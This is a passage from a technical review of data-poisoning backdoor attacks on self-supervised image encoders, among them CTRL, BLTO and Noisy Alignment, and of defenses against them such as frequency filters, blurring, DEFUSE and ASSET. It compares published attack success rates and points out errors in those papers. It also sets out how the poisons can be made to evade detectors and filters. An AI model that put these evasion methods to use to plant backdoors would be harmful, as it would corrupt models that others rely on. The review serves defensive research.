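A developer could probably tolerate the first loss, and perhaps the second, but hardly the third. The true rate for web pictures is unknown because Zeng and colleagues used only curated datasets, but JPEG compression is one reason to expect errors. It divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rounds the DCT coefficients in each. Strong compression removes fine detail inside the blocks but can leave sharp borders between them, so it can either reduce or increase high-frequency content. Captions, logos and screenshots are another reason, because they contain hard edges that a detector trained to find pasted rectangles may well flag.

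Training the detector on the web pictures themselves would reduce the mismatch. In this example, a random sample of the suspect set would be 99.5% clean. That is probably clean enough, but Zeng and colleagues did not try training on contaminated data.

### Triggers with a normal spectrum

Zeng and colleagues also built a smooth trigger to evade their own detector. It keeps high-frequency energy at a normal level, so the average spectrum of the poisoned images resembles that of natural ones. In supervised training on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training set poisoned and mislabeled, it reached an attack success rate of 97.3%. Ordinary triggers with their high frequencies removed averaged 75.5%.

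On GTSRB, the detector's recall was 55.3% for the smooth trigger, compared with at least 92% for every earlier trigger. When the defender made a smooth trigger and tuned the detector on it, recall rose to 85.5%. The published F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, imply a false-positive rate of about 13% after tuning. On CIFAR-10, a detector tuned this way also found an average of 89.4% of pictures with other smoothed triggers that were absent from its training data. A detector tuned on a cruder smoothed pattern recognized that pattern but missed the others.

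These experiments include a rare measurement of the ASR after filtering, and it shows little benefit from filtering the training set. Using the tuned CIFAR-10 detector to reject triggered pictures at test time lowered the ASR to 19.7%, and also cleaning the training set with it seems to have lowered the ASR only to 18.0%. On GTSRB, the two figures were 13.3% and 13.0%. The small gain is plausible at such a high poison rate. If a tenth of the set is poisoned, a detector with 85.5% recall still leaves more than 1% of the set poisoned.

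Later attacks keep other statistics normal. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) limits how much poisoning changes a picture's whole spectrum, not just its high frequencies. Its premise is that earlier frequency triggers, though invisible to people, left recognizable artifacts in the spectrum.

Yue, Lv and colleagues tested the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* on self-supervised encoders, which makes it more relevant here. The attack sets a few frequency components to values near the target class's average, so that no single value looks extreme. With encoders pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-10, the ASR was 92.1% for SimCLR and 91.6% for MoCo-v2. The attack alters images more than CTRL does, with a PSNR of 24.1 dB, and Yue and colleagues concede that anomaly detection in the frequency domain might find it.

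Every poison has nearly the same value in the chosen components, while natural pictures vary widely there. A value that looks ordinary in one picture would look suspicious in 500, so a defender could plot each component over the whole training set and look for a spike. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* argues that simple inspection of the spectrum may fail because the attacker can choose the values freely, but its trigger has the same weakness because it gives every poison the same values. The spike test is an inference from the two designs, not a published result.

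*LADDER* (2024), another attack paper, proposes a detector that measures how the average DCT strength changes from low to high frequencies. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this slope was smaller for clean pictures than for pictures from any attack in the comparison. That is encouraging, but a filter has to judge pictures one at a time, and two groups can overlap heavily even when their averages differ.

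### CTRL and BLTO

Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report running a frequency detector on their poisons, and a non-exhaustive search found no such test by anyone else. Whether one would catch CTRL or BLTO can therefore only be inferred.

CTRL looks vulnerable to frequency inspection. By default, Li and colleagues add 50 to frequency components 15 and 31 of each color channel. In a picture 32 pixels wide, components run from 0 to 31, so these are in the middle and at the top of the range. With the usual scaling of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), adding 50 to one component changes each value in that channel by at most about 3 steps. But natural pictures have little energy at the top of the range, so the addition probably pushes component 31 far outside its normal values. Confining the change to the color channels should not hide it from the detector of Zeng and colleagues,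 because it still alters the red, green and blue values that the detector takes as input.

That detector might still miss CTRL's trigger, because it was trained mostly on alterations that spread energy over many frequency components, while CTRL raises only a few. A simpler test, comparing each component in the color channels with its normal range, seems better suited to a trigger that always uses the same components. The attacker could respond by moving the trigger to lower frequencies. Li and colleagues say this makes the attack more effective but less evasive, so people would notice the poisons more easily.

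BLTO's perturbation varies, so the defender has no fixed component to check. The perturbation can follow a picture's content. Sun and colleagues show one for the class "nautilus" that has tentacle-like shapes. It also survives blurring during training, which suggests that at least part of the working pattern is in the lower frequencies, where natural pictures have most of their energy. A detector that measures only excess high-frequency energy could miss that part.

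BLTO may still leave other traces. A pattern that survives blurring can still contain high frequencies, and BLTO's training objective doesn't reward a normal spectrum. A network generates the perturbation, and if it upsamples, it could leave the kind of artifact that Zeng and colleagues found in generated facial features. BLTO is probably harder to detect than CTRL, but measuring the difference would require testing BLTO's poisons.

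### Blurring or recompressing the whole set

The defender can blur or recompress all the pictures instead of deciding which ones to delete. This avoids false alarms, but every picture loses some detail.

Most published measurements come from supervised models that already contain a backdoor, with the processing applied to test pictures. Yue and colleagues varied the frequency of their CIFAR-10 trigger and applied a Gaussian blur:

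| Frequency of the trigger | PSNR (dB) | ASR without blur | ASR with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 31.2 | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Medium | 24.1 | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Low | 21.6 | 88.2% | 84.7% |

Blurring eliminates the faintest of the three triggers but has little effect on the others, so an attacker can get past it by using a more visible trigger. CTRL's trigger appears to derive from the one in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021). When Yue and colleagues ran the same test on that earlier trigger, its attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 5.4%.

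The blur also reduced accuracy on clean pictures, from 90.6% to 57.3% with the medium-frequency trigger. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, lowered accuracy to 76.5% and left the ASR at 88.7%. These losses probably overstate the harm from filtering a training set, because the model had not been trained on filtered pictures. If a developer filtered the set before pretraining, the encoder could adapt.

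Compression gives a similar result. *Check Your Other Door!* reports that the attack success rate (ASR) dropped to almost zero after 20% JPEG compression of the test pictures. Passing them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a picture, was about as effective. But when the attacker included compressed versions of the poisons in training, the ASR stayed above 80% even beyond 25% compression, where accuracy on clean pictures had dropped by 10 points. The attacker in that paper controls the whole training process, but someone who can only add pictures could also compress some of them first.

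*Checkerboard* (2026), a supervised attack with correctly labeled poisons, uses a two-dimensional version of the alternating row above. Strong averaging over neighboring pixels can suppress its default trigger. A coarser pattern that changes sign every two pixels withstands this averaging much better but requires moderately more poisons.

For contrastive learning, the available evidence is about random blurring as an augmentation. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, it nearly eliminated CTRL's backdoor but not BLTO's. The effect of recompressing an entire pretraining set is harder to predict. JPEG software usually stores color at a lower resolution than brightness, so recompression should erase the higher-frequency component of CTRL's two and may weaken the lower one. But if the encoder still learns a trace of the ripple, the attacker can try to activate it with a stronger trigger at test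 time.

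## BLTO: a perturbation optimized against a simulated victim

CTRL adds the same ripple to every poisoned image. Sun and colleagues argue that this uniformity weakens an attack on contrastive learning, and they designed BLTO (bi-level trigger optimization) to avoid it. Their abstract claims that BLTO can "effectively evade existing state-of-the-art defenses", but ASSET was the only training-set filter they tested, so the claim is mostly about other kinds of defenses.

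### Why a fixed trigger loses its hold

Uniformity pushes each poisoned truck away from other pictures, including the other 499 poisoned trucks. A fixed trigger is the same in all 500, so the encoder can spread them out by giving the trigger less weight.

To check this, Sun and colleagues followed three attacks through 800 epochs of SimCLR training on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, they averaged the embeddings of triggered pictures and measured the similarity of this average to the average truck embedding. They divided the result by the mean similarity to all ten classes, so a value well above 1 means triggered pictures lie closer to trucks than to pictures in general. BLTO reached a high value, while CTRL and the patch attack never did.

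The explanation fits SimCLR better than BYOL and SimSiam, which do not compare different pictures, though the researchers report a similar pattern for both.

### An inner and an outer objective

The attacker needs a perturbation that an encoder will still associate with trucks after training on the poisons. That encoder does not exist yet and will depend on the poisons, so the attacker trains a stand-in, called the surrogate, and optimizes the perturbation against it.

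The inner objective simulates the victim: it trains the surrogate on a set that contains the current poisons. The outer objective adjusts the generator, the network that produces the perturbations, so that the surrogate embeds triggered pictures close to trucks. Together they are

max over ψ of E[ S( f_θ(t₁(g_ψ(x))), f_θ(t₂(x_r)) ) ], where θ minimizes L_CL on D ∪ g_ψ(x_r)

- g_ψ is the generator, with adjustable weights ψ. It takes a picture and returns the triggered version.
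- f_θ is the surrogate encoder, with weights θ.
- x is a clean picture of any class from the attacker's dataset D, and x_r is a picture of the target class.
- t₁ and t₂ are random augmentations.
- S is the similarity between two embeddings, and E is the average over pictures and augmentations.
- L_CL is the contrastive training loss.

The attacker trains the surrogate for a few steps, then the generator for a few steps, then makes new poisons and repeats the cycle. Periodically restarting the surrogate from scratch keeps the generator from producing a perturbation that works on only one encoder.

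Both objectives matter. Sun and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the ASR on CIFAR-10:

| Version of the attack | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objectives | 91.3% | 97.2% | 84.6% |
| Outer objective only | 72.0% | 60.1% | 17.4% |
| Inner objective only | 12.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Without the simulated victim, the attack still works fairly well on SimCLR but almost fails on SimSiam. Without the outer objective, the generator never learns to make pictures resemble trucks, and the attack success rate (ASR) stays near the 10% measured on a clean encoder.

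Optimizing a perturbation for supervised training isn't enough either. Narcissus, which does this, reached 73.0% on SimCLR and 58.6% on BYOL but only 3.5% on SimSiam. It could change pixel values by up to 32 steps, four times BLTO's limit.

### Results at a 1% poison rate

The main experiments use a 1% poison rate and a maximum change of 8/255. The surrogate is always a SimSiam encoder, whatever method the victim uses.

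| Dataset | Target class | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | truck | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | apple | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | nautilus | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

In the same runs on CIFAR-10, CTRL and the patch attack both stayed below 35%. With BLTO, accuracy on clean pictures was within 1.1 percentage points of the clean encoder's in every case.

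The attack also transfers to networks that differ from the surrogate. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 86.8% to 93.4% over eight convolutional networks, and with a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 it was 82.7%. The choice of surrogate matters more, since a BYOL surrogate lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 72% and 76%.

In these experiments the attacker has more information than the stated threat model allows. He optimizes the generator on the rest of the victim's training set and, on ImageNet-100, poisons all 1,300 nautilus pictures. Sun and colleagues relaxed the first condition by training the victim on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ASR was still 95.7% when only a quarter of the mixture came from CIFAR-10.

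Some of the other figures are inconsistent. BYOL on CIFAR-10 appears as 94.8% in one table and 97.2% in another. The MoCo results list an ASR of 90.9% for an encoder with no backdoor, and two of the entries match figures from the SimCLR experiments, so the table probably contains a copying error.

BLTO's sensitivity to SimCLR's temperature is more worrying. The ASR was 10.2% at a temperature of 0.1, 12.2% at 0.2, 26.8% at 0.5 and 81.9% at 0.8. None of these matches the main result of 91.3%. The experiment that tracked three attacks through training used a temperature of 0.2. If the temperature figures are right, BLTO hardly works on SimCLR at common temperatures. The figures do not apply to BYOL or SimSiam, which have no temperature.

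### Seven defenses, one filter

Sun and colleagues divide the defenses into detection and mitigation, which groups ASSET with methods that don't use the training set. The table instead sorts the defenses by what the defender examines or changes. All the tests use CIFAR-10. In the repair tests, the undefended encoder had an ASR of 90.3% and an accuracy of 91.0%.

| Defense | What the defender does | Reported result |
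|---|---|---|
| ASSET | filters the training set | misses about 95% of the poisons |
| Neural Cleanse | inspects the trained model | anomaly index 1.34 (above 2 means a backdoor) |
| SSL-Cleanse | inspects the encoder | anomaly index 1.56 (same threshold) |
| DECREE | inspects the encoder | score above 0.1 (below 0.1 means a backdoor) |
| CLP | repairs the model | ASR 87.6%, accuracy 85.1% |
| I-BAU | repairs the model | ASR 56.9%, accuracy 80.3% |
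| Distillation | trains a replacement encoder | ASR 81.1%, accuracy 89.5% |

The three inspection methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the network and treat an unusually small one as evidence of a backdoor. BLTO spreads its perturbation over the whole image, so they are unlikely to reconstruct a small trigger. Neural Cleanse also missed the kind of trigger CTRL uses in supervised training, so its failure here is weak evidence that BLTO is special.

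The repair results are more impressive because the defender had generous resources. I-BAU finds perturbations that fool the model and trains the model to resist them. Both I-BAU and distillation used the entire clean CIFAR-10 training set, and a defender who had that set would have little need for the poisoned one. CLP removes more channels as its threshold falls. The researchers tried a range of thresholds, and the ASR stayed high at most of those that kept accuracy above 80%. However, a perturbation that also fools clean encoders could still work after a repair that removed the backdoor.

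Sun and colleagues do not report retraining an encoder on the images that remained after ASSET filtering, and they did not test activation clustering, SCAn or spectral signatures on BLTO.

### Why closeness should defeat a cluster screen

BLTO's outer objective works directly against latent separability by raising the similarity between triggered pictures and the target class.

The ASR is evidence that the perturbation places triggered pictures near trucks in the embedding space. In most of these experiments, the victim's classifier labels a picture by its nearest neighbors among clean training pictures. An ASR of 91.3% therefore means trucks dominate the nearest neighbors of about nine in ten triggered pictures. The researchers also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, where the triggered pictures overlap the trucks. The plot is weaker evidence, because reducing hundreds of dimensions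 to two can hide a gap between the groups.

The poisons in the training set should lie even closer to the clean truck images. The generator learns to make a cat image resemble a truck to the encoder, but the attacker applies it to images that already show trucks. If the perturbation pushes these images toward the center of the truck class, a spectral signatures filter would give them low scores and delete clean truck images instead.

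The condition for the spectral signatures guarantee also becomes harder to meet as the poisons move closer to the class. If poisons make up a tenth of the class and have an average similarity of 0.9 to clean trucks, the standard deviation must be below about 0.06 in every direction, less than half the limit at a similarity of 0.5. Activation clustering and SCAn have a similar problem. A defender who groups pictures without labels would probably find the poisons in an ordinary truck cluster, and deleting that cluster would remove the clean trucks too.

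This argument rests on BLTO's objective, not on a measured failure of those filters. The published similarities and plots are for triggered images in general, and none of them measures a filter's recall on the 500 poisons.

### Test-time detectors from 2026

Two defenses from 2026 reportedly work against BLTO, but mainly on pictures given to an encoder after it has been trained. *DEFUSE* checks whether an embedding matches the picture it came from. The defender adapts an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to produce a picture from the suspect encoder's embedding, then uses a separate, trusted encoder to compare this picture with the original. If a cat picture containing the trigger has a truck-like embedding, the generator produces something like a truck, and the mismatch reveals the trigger.

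The test used a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisons, on which BLTO had an ASR of 87.2%. Each detector had to separate triggered validation pictures from clean ones:

| Detector | Recall on BLTO | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DEFUSE | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| DECREE | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| DeDe | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| DBCL | 50.8% | 50.8% |

DeDe also reconstructs pictures from embeddings, but compares them with the originals pixel by pixel. DBCL looks for unusual local density in embedding space. Both detectors' scores are near 50%, which suggests that half of the pictures carried the trigger. If so, neither did better than chance, and DEFUSE's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, DEFUSE would flag 564 of the 650 poisons in a training set of 127,000 pictures, along with about 25,000 clean pictures, a precision of 2.2%.

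In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect encoder with two trusted ones. One network learns to recognize when the encoders' embeddings of a picture are compatible, and another learns to replace an incompatible embedding with a compatible one. Across seven attacks that included BLTO, the defense lowered the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5%. The attacker in these tests controls the encoder's training, and the defender never sees the training set.

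Neither method should transfer easily to filtering. At test time, BLTO makes the encoder place a picture of a cat among trucks. The encoder also places a poisoned training image among trucks, but that image does show a truck, so the reconstructed picture should match it and a trusted encoder should place it there too.

A filtering experiment in *DEFUSE* is consistent with this, although it leaves out BLTO and CTRL. The experiment poisons 1% of the data and caps each defense's removals at 10%. On the patch attack, DEFUSE's recall was 43.8%, compared with 85.2% in the test on validation pictures. The limit on removals may account for part of the lower recall. The ASR fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. Adding a classifier trained to recognize poisons raised recall to 99.8% and reduced the ASR to 0.1%, but the patch is a visible square, which is easy for such a classifier to learn.

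### What could still give the poisons away

Poisons that overlap the target class may still be packed unusually close together. Sun and colleagues provide a hint of this with uniformity loss, which rises as embeddings crowd together. During SimCLR training, the loss on triggered pictures was much higher for BLTO than for CTRL or the patch. They consider this a strength of the attack, because the encoder fails to spread the triggered pictures apart. But the crowding may also help a defender, since the density filter used crowding to find nearly all of CTRL's poisons on CIFAR-10.

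The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers triggered pictures and does not show whether BLTO's poisons cluster more tightly than clean trucks do. If the clean trucks are just as dense, the filter cannot use density to tell the two groups apart, and can remove the poisons only by deleting the clean trucks too.

DBCL's poor result does not settle the question. It also scored near chance on CTRL in the *DEFUSE* comparison, though on a different kind of encoder. Detectors like DBCL compare the density around an image with the density around its neighbors. Inside an evenly packed group the two are about equal, so every member looks normal. A filter that clusters the whole training set and deletes the densest groups could still find such a group. Running that filter on a training set that contains BLTO's poisons, then retraining on the remaining images, would test this.

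The generator might also leave a recognizable pattern in the images it alters, such as repeated textures from upsampling. The code for BLTO is public, so a defender could train generators for many target classes, apply them to clean pictures and train a classifier to tell the altered copies from the originals. This would extend Zeng and colleagues' use of imitation triggers to optimized perturbations.

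Such a classifier would be useful only if it recognized generators it had not seen in training, because the attacker could change the generator's architecture or add a penalty for recognizable textures to the outer objective.

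## Re-tests of CTRL and BLTO under standard training

A poison that evades a filter does harm only if it then plants a backdoor. The success rates given so far for CTRL and BLTO come mostly from the attacks' designers, but other researchers have since run the attacks. Sun and colleagues used CTRL as a baseline for BLTO, and Chen and colleagues used both as baselines for their own attack, Noisy Alignment. Dai and colleagues, who had no attack to promote, wanted to know whether a dataset's owner could poison it as a watermark that would show up in any encoder trained on it.

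### CTRL with and without blur

The table compares these runs with Li and colleagues' original results. The blur column shows whether the victim randomly blurred the training views.

| Dataset | Measured by | Poison rate | Blur | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | 1% | no | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Sun and colleagues | 1% | no | 32.2% | 23.9% | 34.8% | not tested |
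| CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 5% | yes | 22.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 5% | no | 81.1% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dai and colleagues | 1% | not stated | 97.9% | about 66% | 93.2% | about 10% |
| ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues | 1% | no | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% | not tested |
| ImageNet-100 | Sun and colleagues | 1% | no | 46.6% | 43.2% | 35.6% | not tested |
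| ImageNet-100 | Chen and colleagues | 0.5% | yes | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Dai and colleagues | 1% | not stated | near chance | near chance | near chance | near chance |

Chen and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 poison rate as 0.5%, but they also report about 2,500 poisons, which is 5% of the 50,000 training images. The count is probably right, because it equals half of one class, and so does their count of 650 poisons on ImageNet-100. If so, CTRL had five times as many poisons as in the original experiments and still barely worked when the victim used blur.

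Blur suppresses fine waves much more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the number of cycles per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 picture, CTRL's two components have about 0.23 and 0.48 cycles per pixel. At σ = 1, blurring in one direction leaves about a third of the coarser wave and 1% of the finer one. Enlarging a small crop before the blur stretches the ripple, so some of it can survive. But Chen and colleagues blur each view with a probability of one half, at strengths from 0.1 to 2, so both views of a poison escape the blur only about a quarter of the time.

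Sun and colleagues found the same weakness on ImageNet-100 with SimSiam. Adding blur lowered CTRL's ASR from 35.6% to 1.0%, while BLTO's went from 98.6% to 99.1%. BLTO had an advantage in this test because its designers included blur when they trained the generator.

A developer may well use blur without thinking of backdoors, since it is a common augmentation. Accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher with blur in the CIFAR-10 runs of Chen and colleagues, but 1 to 3 points lower in the ImageNet-100 runs of Sun and colleagues.

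### What blur leaves unexplained

Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues used blur by default, yet their results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 differ by 53 points. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the victim's training. Their encoders reach about 90% accuracy on clean images, close to the 90.6% in the original SimCLR paper, while Li and colleagues' encoders reach about 80%. Sun and colleagues argue that a real victim would prefer the more accurate encoder.

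On CIFAR-10, the results of Dai and colleagues fit this explanation. Their encoders were 75% to 85% accurate, and CTRL worked very well on SimCLR and SimSiam. The results on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100 do not fit it. On ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues' encoders were far more accurate than those of Li and colleagues (71% against 42% for SimCLR), but CTRL's ASR was more than twice as high on them. On CIFAR-100 with BYOL, the ASR was 85.7%, compared with 42.3% in the original. Encoder accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well CTRL works.

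These figures also make it harder to blame the gap on rivalry. Sun and colleagues had a reason to make CTRL look weak, but with two of the three methods they reported better results for it on ImageNet-100 than its designers did. Chen and colleagues published the run without blur, which restores most of CTRL's success. A rival may still have tuned CTRL less carefully than its own attack, which would be hard to detect from the published numbers.

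Training length seems a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues observed that CTRL's ASR can decline late in training, and they report the final value instead of the highest. But they trained for only 300 epochs, compared with 600 for Dai and colleagues and 800 in the experiment where Sun and colleagues tracked CTRL on CIFAR-10.

The trigger's strength may matter more. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), which re-runs CTRL to test a method for removing backdoors, lists a single strength of 100 for CIFAR-10 and describes its settings as recommended. Li and colleagues use 100 only at test time and 50 in the poisons. Dai and colleagues do not state their strength, but if they poisoned at 100, that could help explain their 97.9%.

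Image size could explain part of the failure on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, while Dai and colleagues used 224 by 224. One component can change a color value by at most about 100/N steps in an image N pixels wide, so the 3 steps on CIFAR-10 become less than half a step at 224 pixels, which rounding could largely erase. This applies only if the software transforms the whole image at once. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* uses a 32-pixel trigger window, which presumably means that its software transforms the image in blocks and keeps the ripple at full strength.

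Dai and colleagues also blame picture size, and their measurements of visible change are consistent with this. CTRL's structural similarity to the original picture rose from 0.954 on CIFAR-10 to 0.993 on ImageNet-100, so the ripple became even fainter. But their ImageNet-100 result is weak evidence against CTRL in particular, because the visible patch attack also stayed near chance there and the clean encoders were only 32% to 51% accurate.

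Chen and colleagues' ImageNet-100 runs are more informative, because the patch attack worked in them, with an ASR between 33.9% and 70.2%. CTRL's trigger had no visible effect on most of these encoders. With MoCo v2, accuracy was 67.6% both with and without the trigger.

### BLTO on a clean encoder

BLTO did much better in the same experiments, with an ASR of about 99% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues report that its trigger still had an ASR of 80% to 90% on encoders trained without any poison, which they attribute to the strong resemblance between BLTO's triggered images and the target class.

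This is plausible because the attacker optimizes the trigger against a surrogate encoder. Encoders trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, so a perturbation that causes errors in one can cause errors in another. Researchers call such a change to a test picture an adversarial perturbation, and it requires no poisoned training data.

To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues report a normalized ASR. They do not give a formula, but subtracting the clean encoder's ASR fits their description. With MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the ASR is 99.1% and the normalized ASR is 13.1%, which implies 86.0% on a clean encoder. The table applies the same subtraction to every method. Its last column gives the normalized ASR as a share of the pictures that the trigger would not have moved to the target class on a clean encoder.

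| Dataset | Method | ASR, poisoned encoder | Normalized ASR | Implied ASR, clean encoder | Share of remaining pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 17.7% | 81.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 15.6% | 83.1% | 92% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% | 38% |
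| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 23.1% | 8.5% | 25% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 41% |

The normalized figures on CIFAR-10 look small partly because the trigger's success rate had little room to rise. If the trigger already works on 86% of pictures without poisoning, poisoning can add at most 14 points, and it added 13.1. The poisons may therefore plant a strong backdoor that the test can hardly measure.

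Filtering can't be expected to lower the ASR below the figure measured on a clean encoder. On CIFAR-10, a filter that removed every BLTO poison would lower the ASR only from about 99% to between 80% and 90%. Stopping the remaining attacks would require an encoder that resists such perturbations or a check on images at test time. On ImageNet-100, most of the effect comes from the poisons, so a good filter could prevent most of the harm.

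Sun and colleagues measured 81.1% after distillation, which is also within the range for encoders that never had a backdoor. Distillation may therefore have removed the backdoor completely and left only the adversarial effect.

### The missing trigger in BLTO's baseline

Sun and colleagues report a much lower baseline. Their encoders without a backdoor have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They do not say which trigger, if any, they put on the test images.

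The baseline tests appear to have used no trigger, or one with no effect. All nine baseline figures are within 0.4 percentage points of the target class's share of the test pictures, about the share an encoder would assign to that class without a trigger. Such a baseline cannot show how much of BLTO's 91.3% comes from the poison.

Some of their other results are hard to reconcile with the claim of Chen and colleagues. BLTO's ASR was only 10% to 12% at low SimCLR temperatures. A perturbation that fools clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time should have done far better, unless the temperature also changes how easily an encoder is fooled. BLTO's ASR also rose with the poison rate, which means the poisons contributed something in their setup. The 90.9% they list for a clean MoCo encoder is probably a copying error and is not usable evidence for either side. Applying BLTO's trigger to one of their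 own clean encoders would settle the matter.

In a partial check from 2026, Dai and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-10 with encoders pretrained on other, clean datasets, including STL-10, which has similar classes. They measured how much a trigger draws pictures of different classes together by taking the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of triggered pictures and subtracting the same average for clean pictures.

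| Method | CTRL, poisoned | CTRL, clean | BLTO, poisoned | BLTO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.315 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.043 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.028 |
| BYOL | 0.120 | 0.008 | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| SimSiam | 0.202 | 0.004 | 0.122 | 0.011 |

CTRL's trigger has almost no effect on the clean encoders, so any effect it has elsewhere comes from the poisons. On clean encoders, BLTO's trigger retains about a third of its effect with three methods and about a tenth with SimSiam. A trigger made for ImageNet-100 retains between 29% and 55% of its effect on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. These results support the idea of an adversarial component but do not establish its size, because the measure does not show which class the pictures move toward and the clean encoders were trained on different data.

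### How well BLTO works on larger pictures

Dai and colleagues confirm that BLTO is strong on CIFAR-10, where its ordinary attack success rate (ASR) reached 90.8% to 92.8% across the four methods at a 1% poison rate. On ImageNet-100, its ASR was about 10 points lower and fluctuated during training.

Published results for BLTO with SimSiam on ImageNet-100 vary widely. Chen and colleagues measured 31.6% with about 650 poisons, while *DEFUSE* reports 87.2% with the same number and Sun and colleagues report 98.6% with twice as many. The poison rate therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that augmentation damages BLTO's faint trigger, but a blur test by Sun and colleagues suggests otherwise. The choice of target class or how the generator was trained could also be responsible, since an attacker has to optimize a new generator for each target.

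### Noisy Alignment, a visible attack

The poisons in Noisy Alignment, the composite pictures on which PatchSearch did badly, are easy to see. One half has a colored square on a picture of anything, such as a cat, and the other half shows the target object, such as a truck. During training, one random crop may contain the square and part of the cat while the other contains the truck. The optimizer then makes the two crops' embeddings similar.

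Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks do not teach the encoder to ignore what lies under the trigger. Let u be the embedding of a truck, scaled to length 1, and v the embedding of a cat with the trigger. Split v into a part αu that points toward the truck and a leftover part v⊥ at right angles to it. Their similarity is then

α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

With α = 1 and a leftover part of length 1, the similarity is 0.71. Halving the leftover part raises it to 0.89 with α unchanged. In an ordinary patch attack, the square appears only on trucks, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to shrink the cat's part of the embedding, whereas the composite poisons add that pressure.

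On ImageNet-100 at a 0.5% poison rate, the ASR was 64.8% with SimCLR, 71.4% with BYOL, 84.8% with MoCo v2 and 97.1% with SimSiam. The attack beat BLTO with every method except BYOL. Dai and colleagues found it even stronger, with an ASR close to 100% for three methods and about 85% for MoCo v2. The attack depends heavily on cropping. When Chen and colleagues made every crop cover at least 80% of the picture, the ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy also fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

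A person would spot these poisons at once, since their structural similarity to the original pictures is only 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet-100. Programs did much worse. On ImageNet-100, DeDe, the reconstruction-based detector, had a recall of 49% and a precision of 57%. Its AUC was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the precision probably reflects a test set that was about half poison. In that case DeDe flagged about 37% of the clean pictures. On a training set with 650 poisons among 127,000 pictures, it would flag about 320 poisons and 47,000 clean pictures, a precision below 1%.

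SCAn did no better on these composites than on CTRL's invisible trigger. On CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, it identified the poisoned class but found only 28.7% of the poisons, almost the same as its 28% on CTRL. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, it flagged 3.7% of the poisons and 4.9% of the clean images, which is worse than random selection. Activation clustering also failed. Beatrix reached 96% recall and 95% precision on CIFAR-10, but it had a set of clean images to learn from.

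A person notices the seam between two unrelated pictures, but none of these filters checks for it. A classifier trained on imitations of these composites might detect the seam easily, though Chen and colleagues did not test one. By contrast, most people would miss CTRL's ripple at a glance, but the density filter found nearly all of its poisons on CIFAR-10.

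## ASSET and INACTIVE: a detector for unlabeled data and an attack said to evade it

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that works on unlabeled pictures. The filter found more than 90% of CTRL's poisons in every setting tested. Most filters rely on poisons already standing apart from clean pictures in an encoder's embedding space. With ASSET (Active Separation via Offset), the defender trains a separate network to respond differently to poisons and clean pictures, which requires a small set of pictures known to be clean.

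Two groups report that their own attacks evade ASSET. Sun and colleagues tested ASSET on BLTO, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on INACTIVE, using a training set that contained only poisons.

### Two opposed objectives

The defender has the suspect training set D and a trusted set B, which holds 1,000 unlabeled pictures by default. The detector is a network that returns k numbers for each picture, f₁(x) to f_k(x), with average f̄(x). Its loss on a picture is the variance of those numbers:

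L(x) = (1/k) Σ [ f_i(x) − f̄(x) ]²

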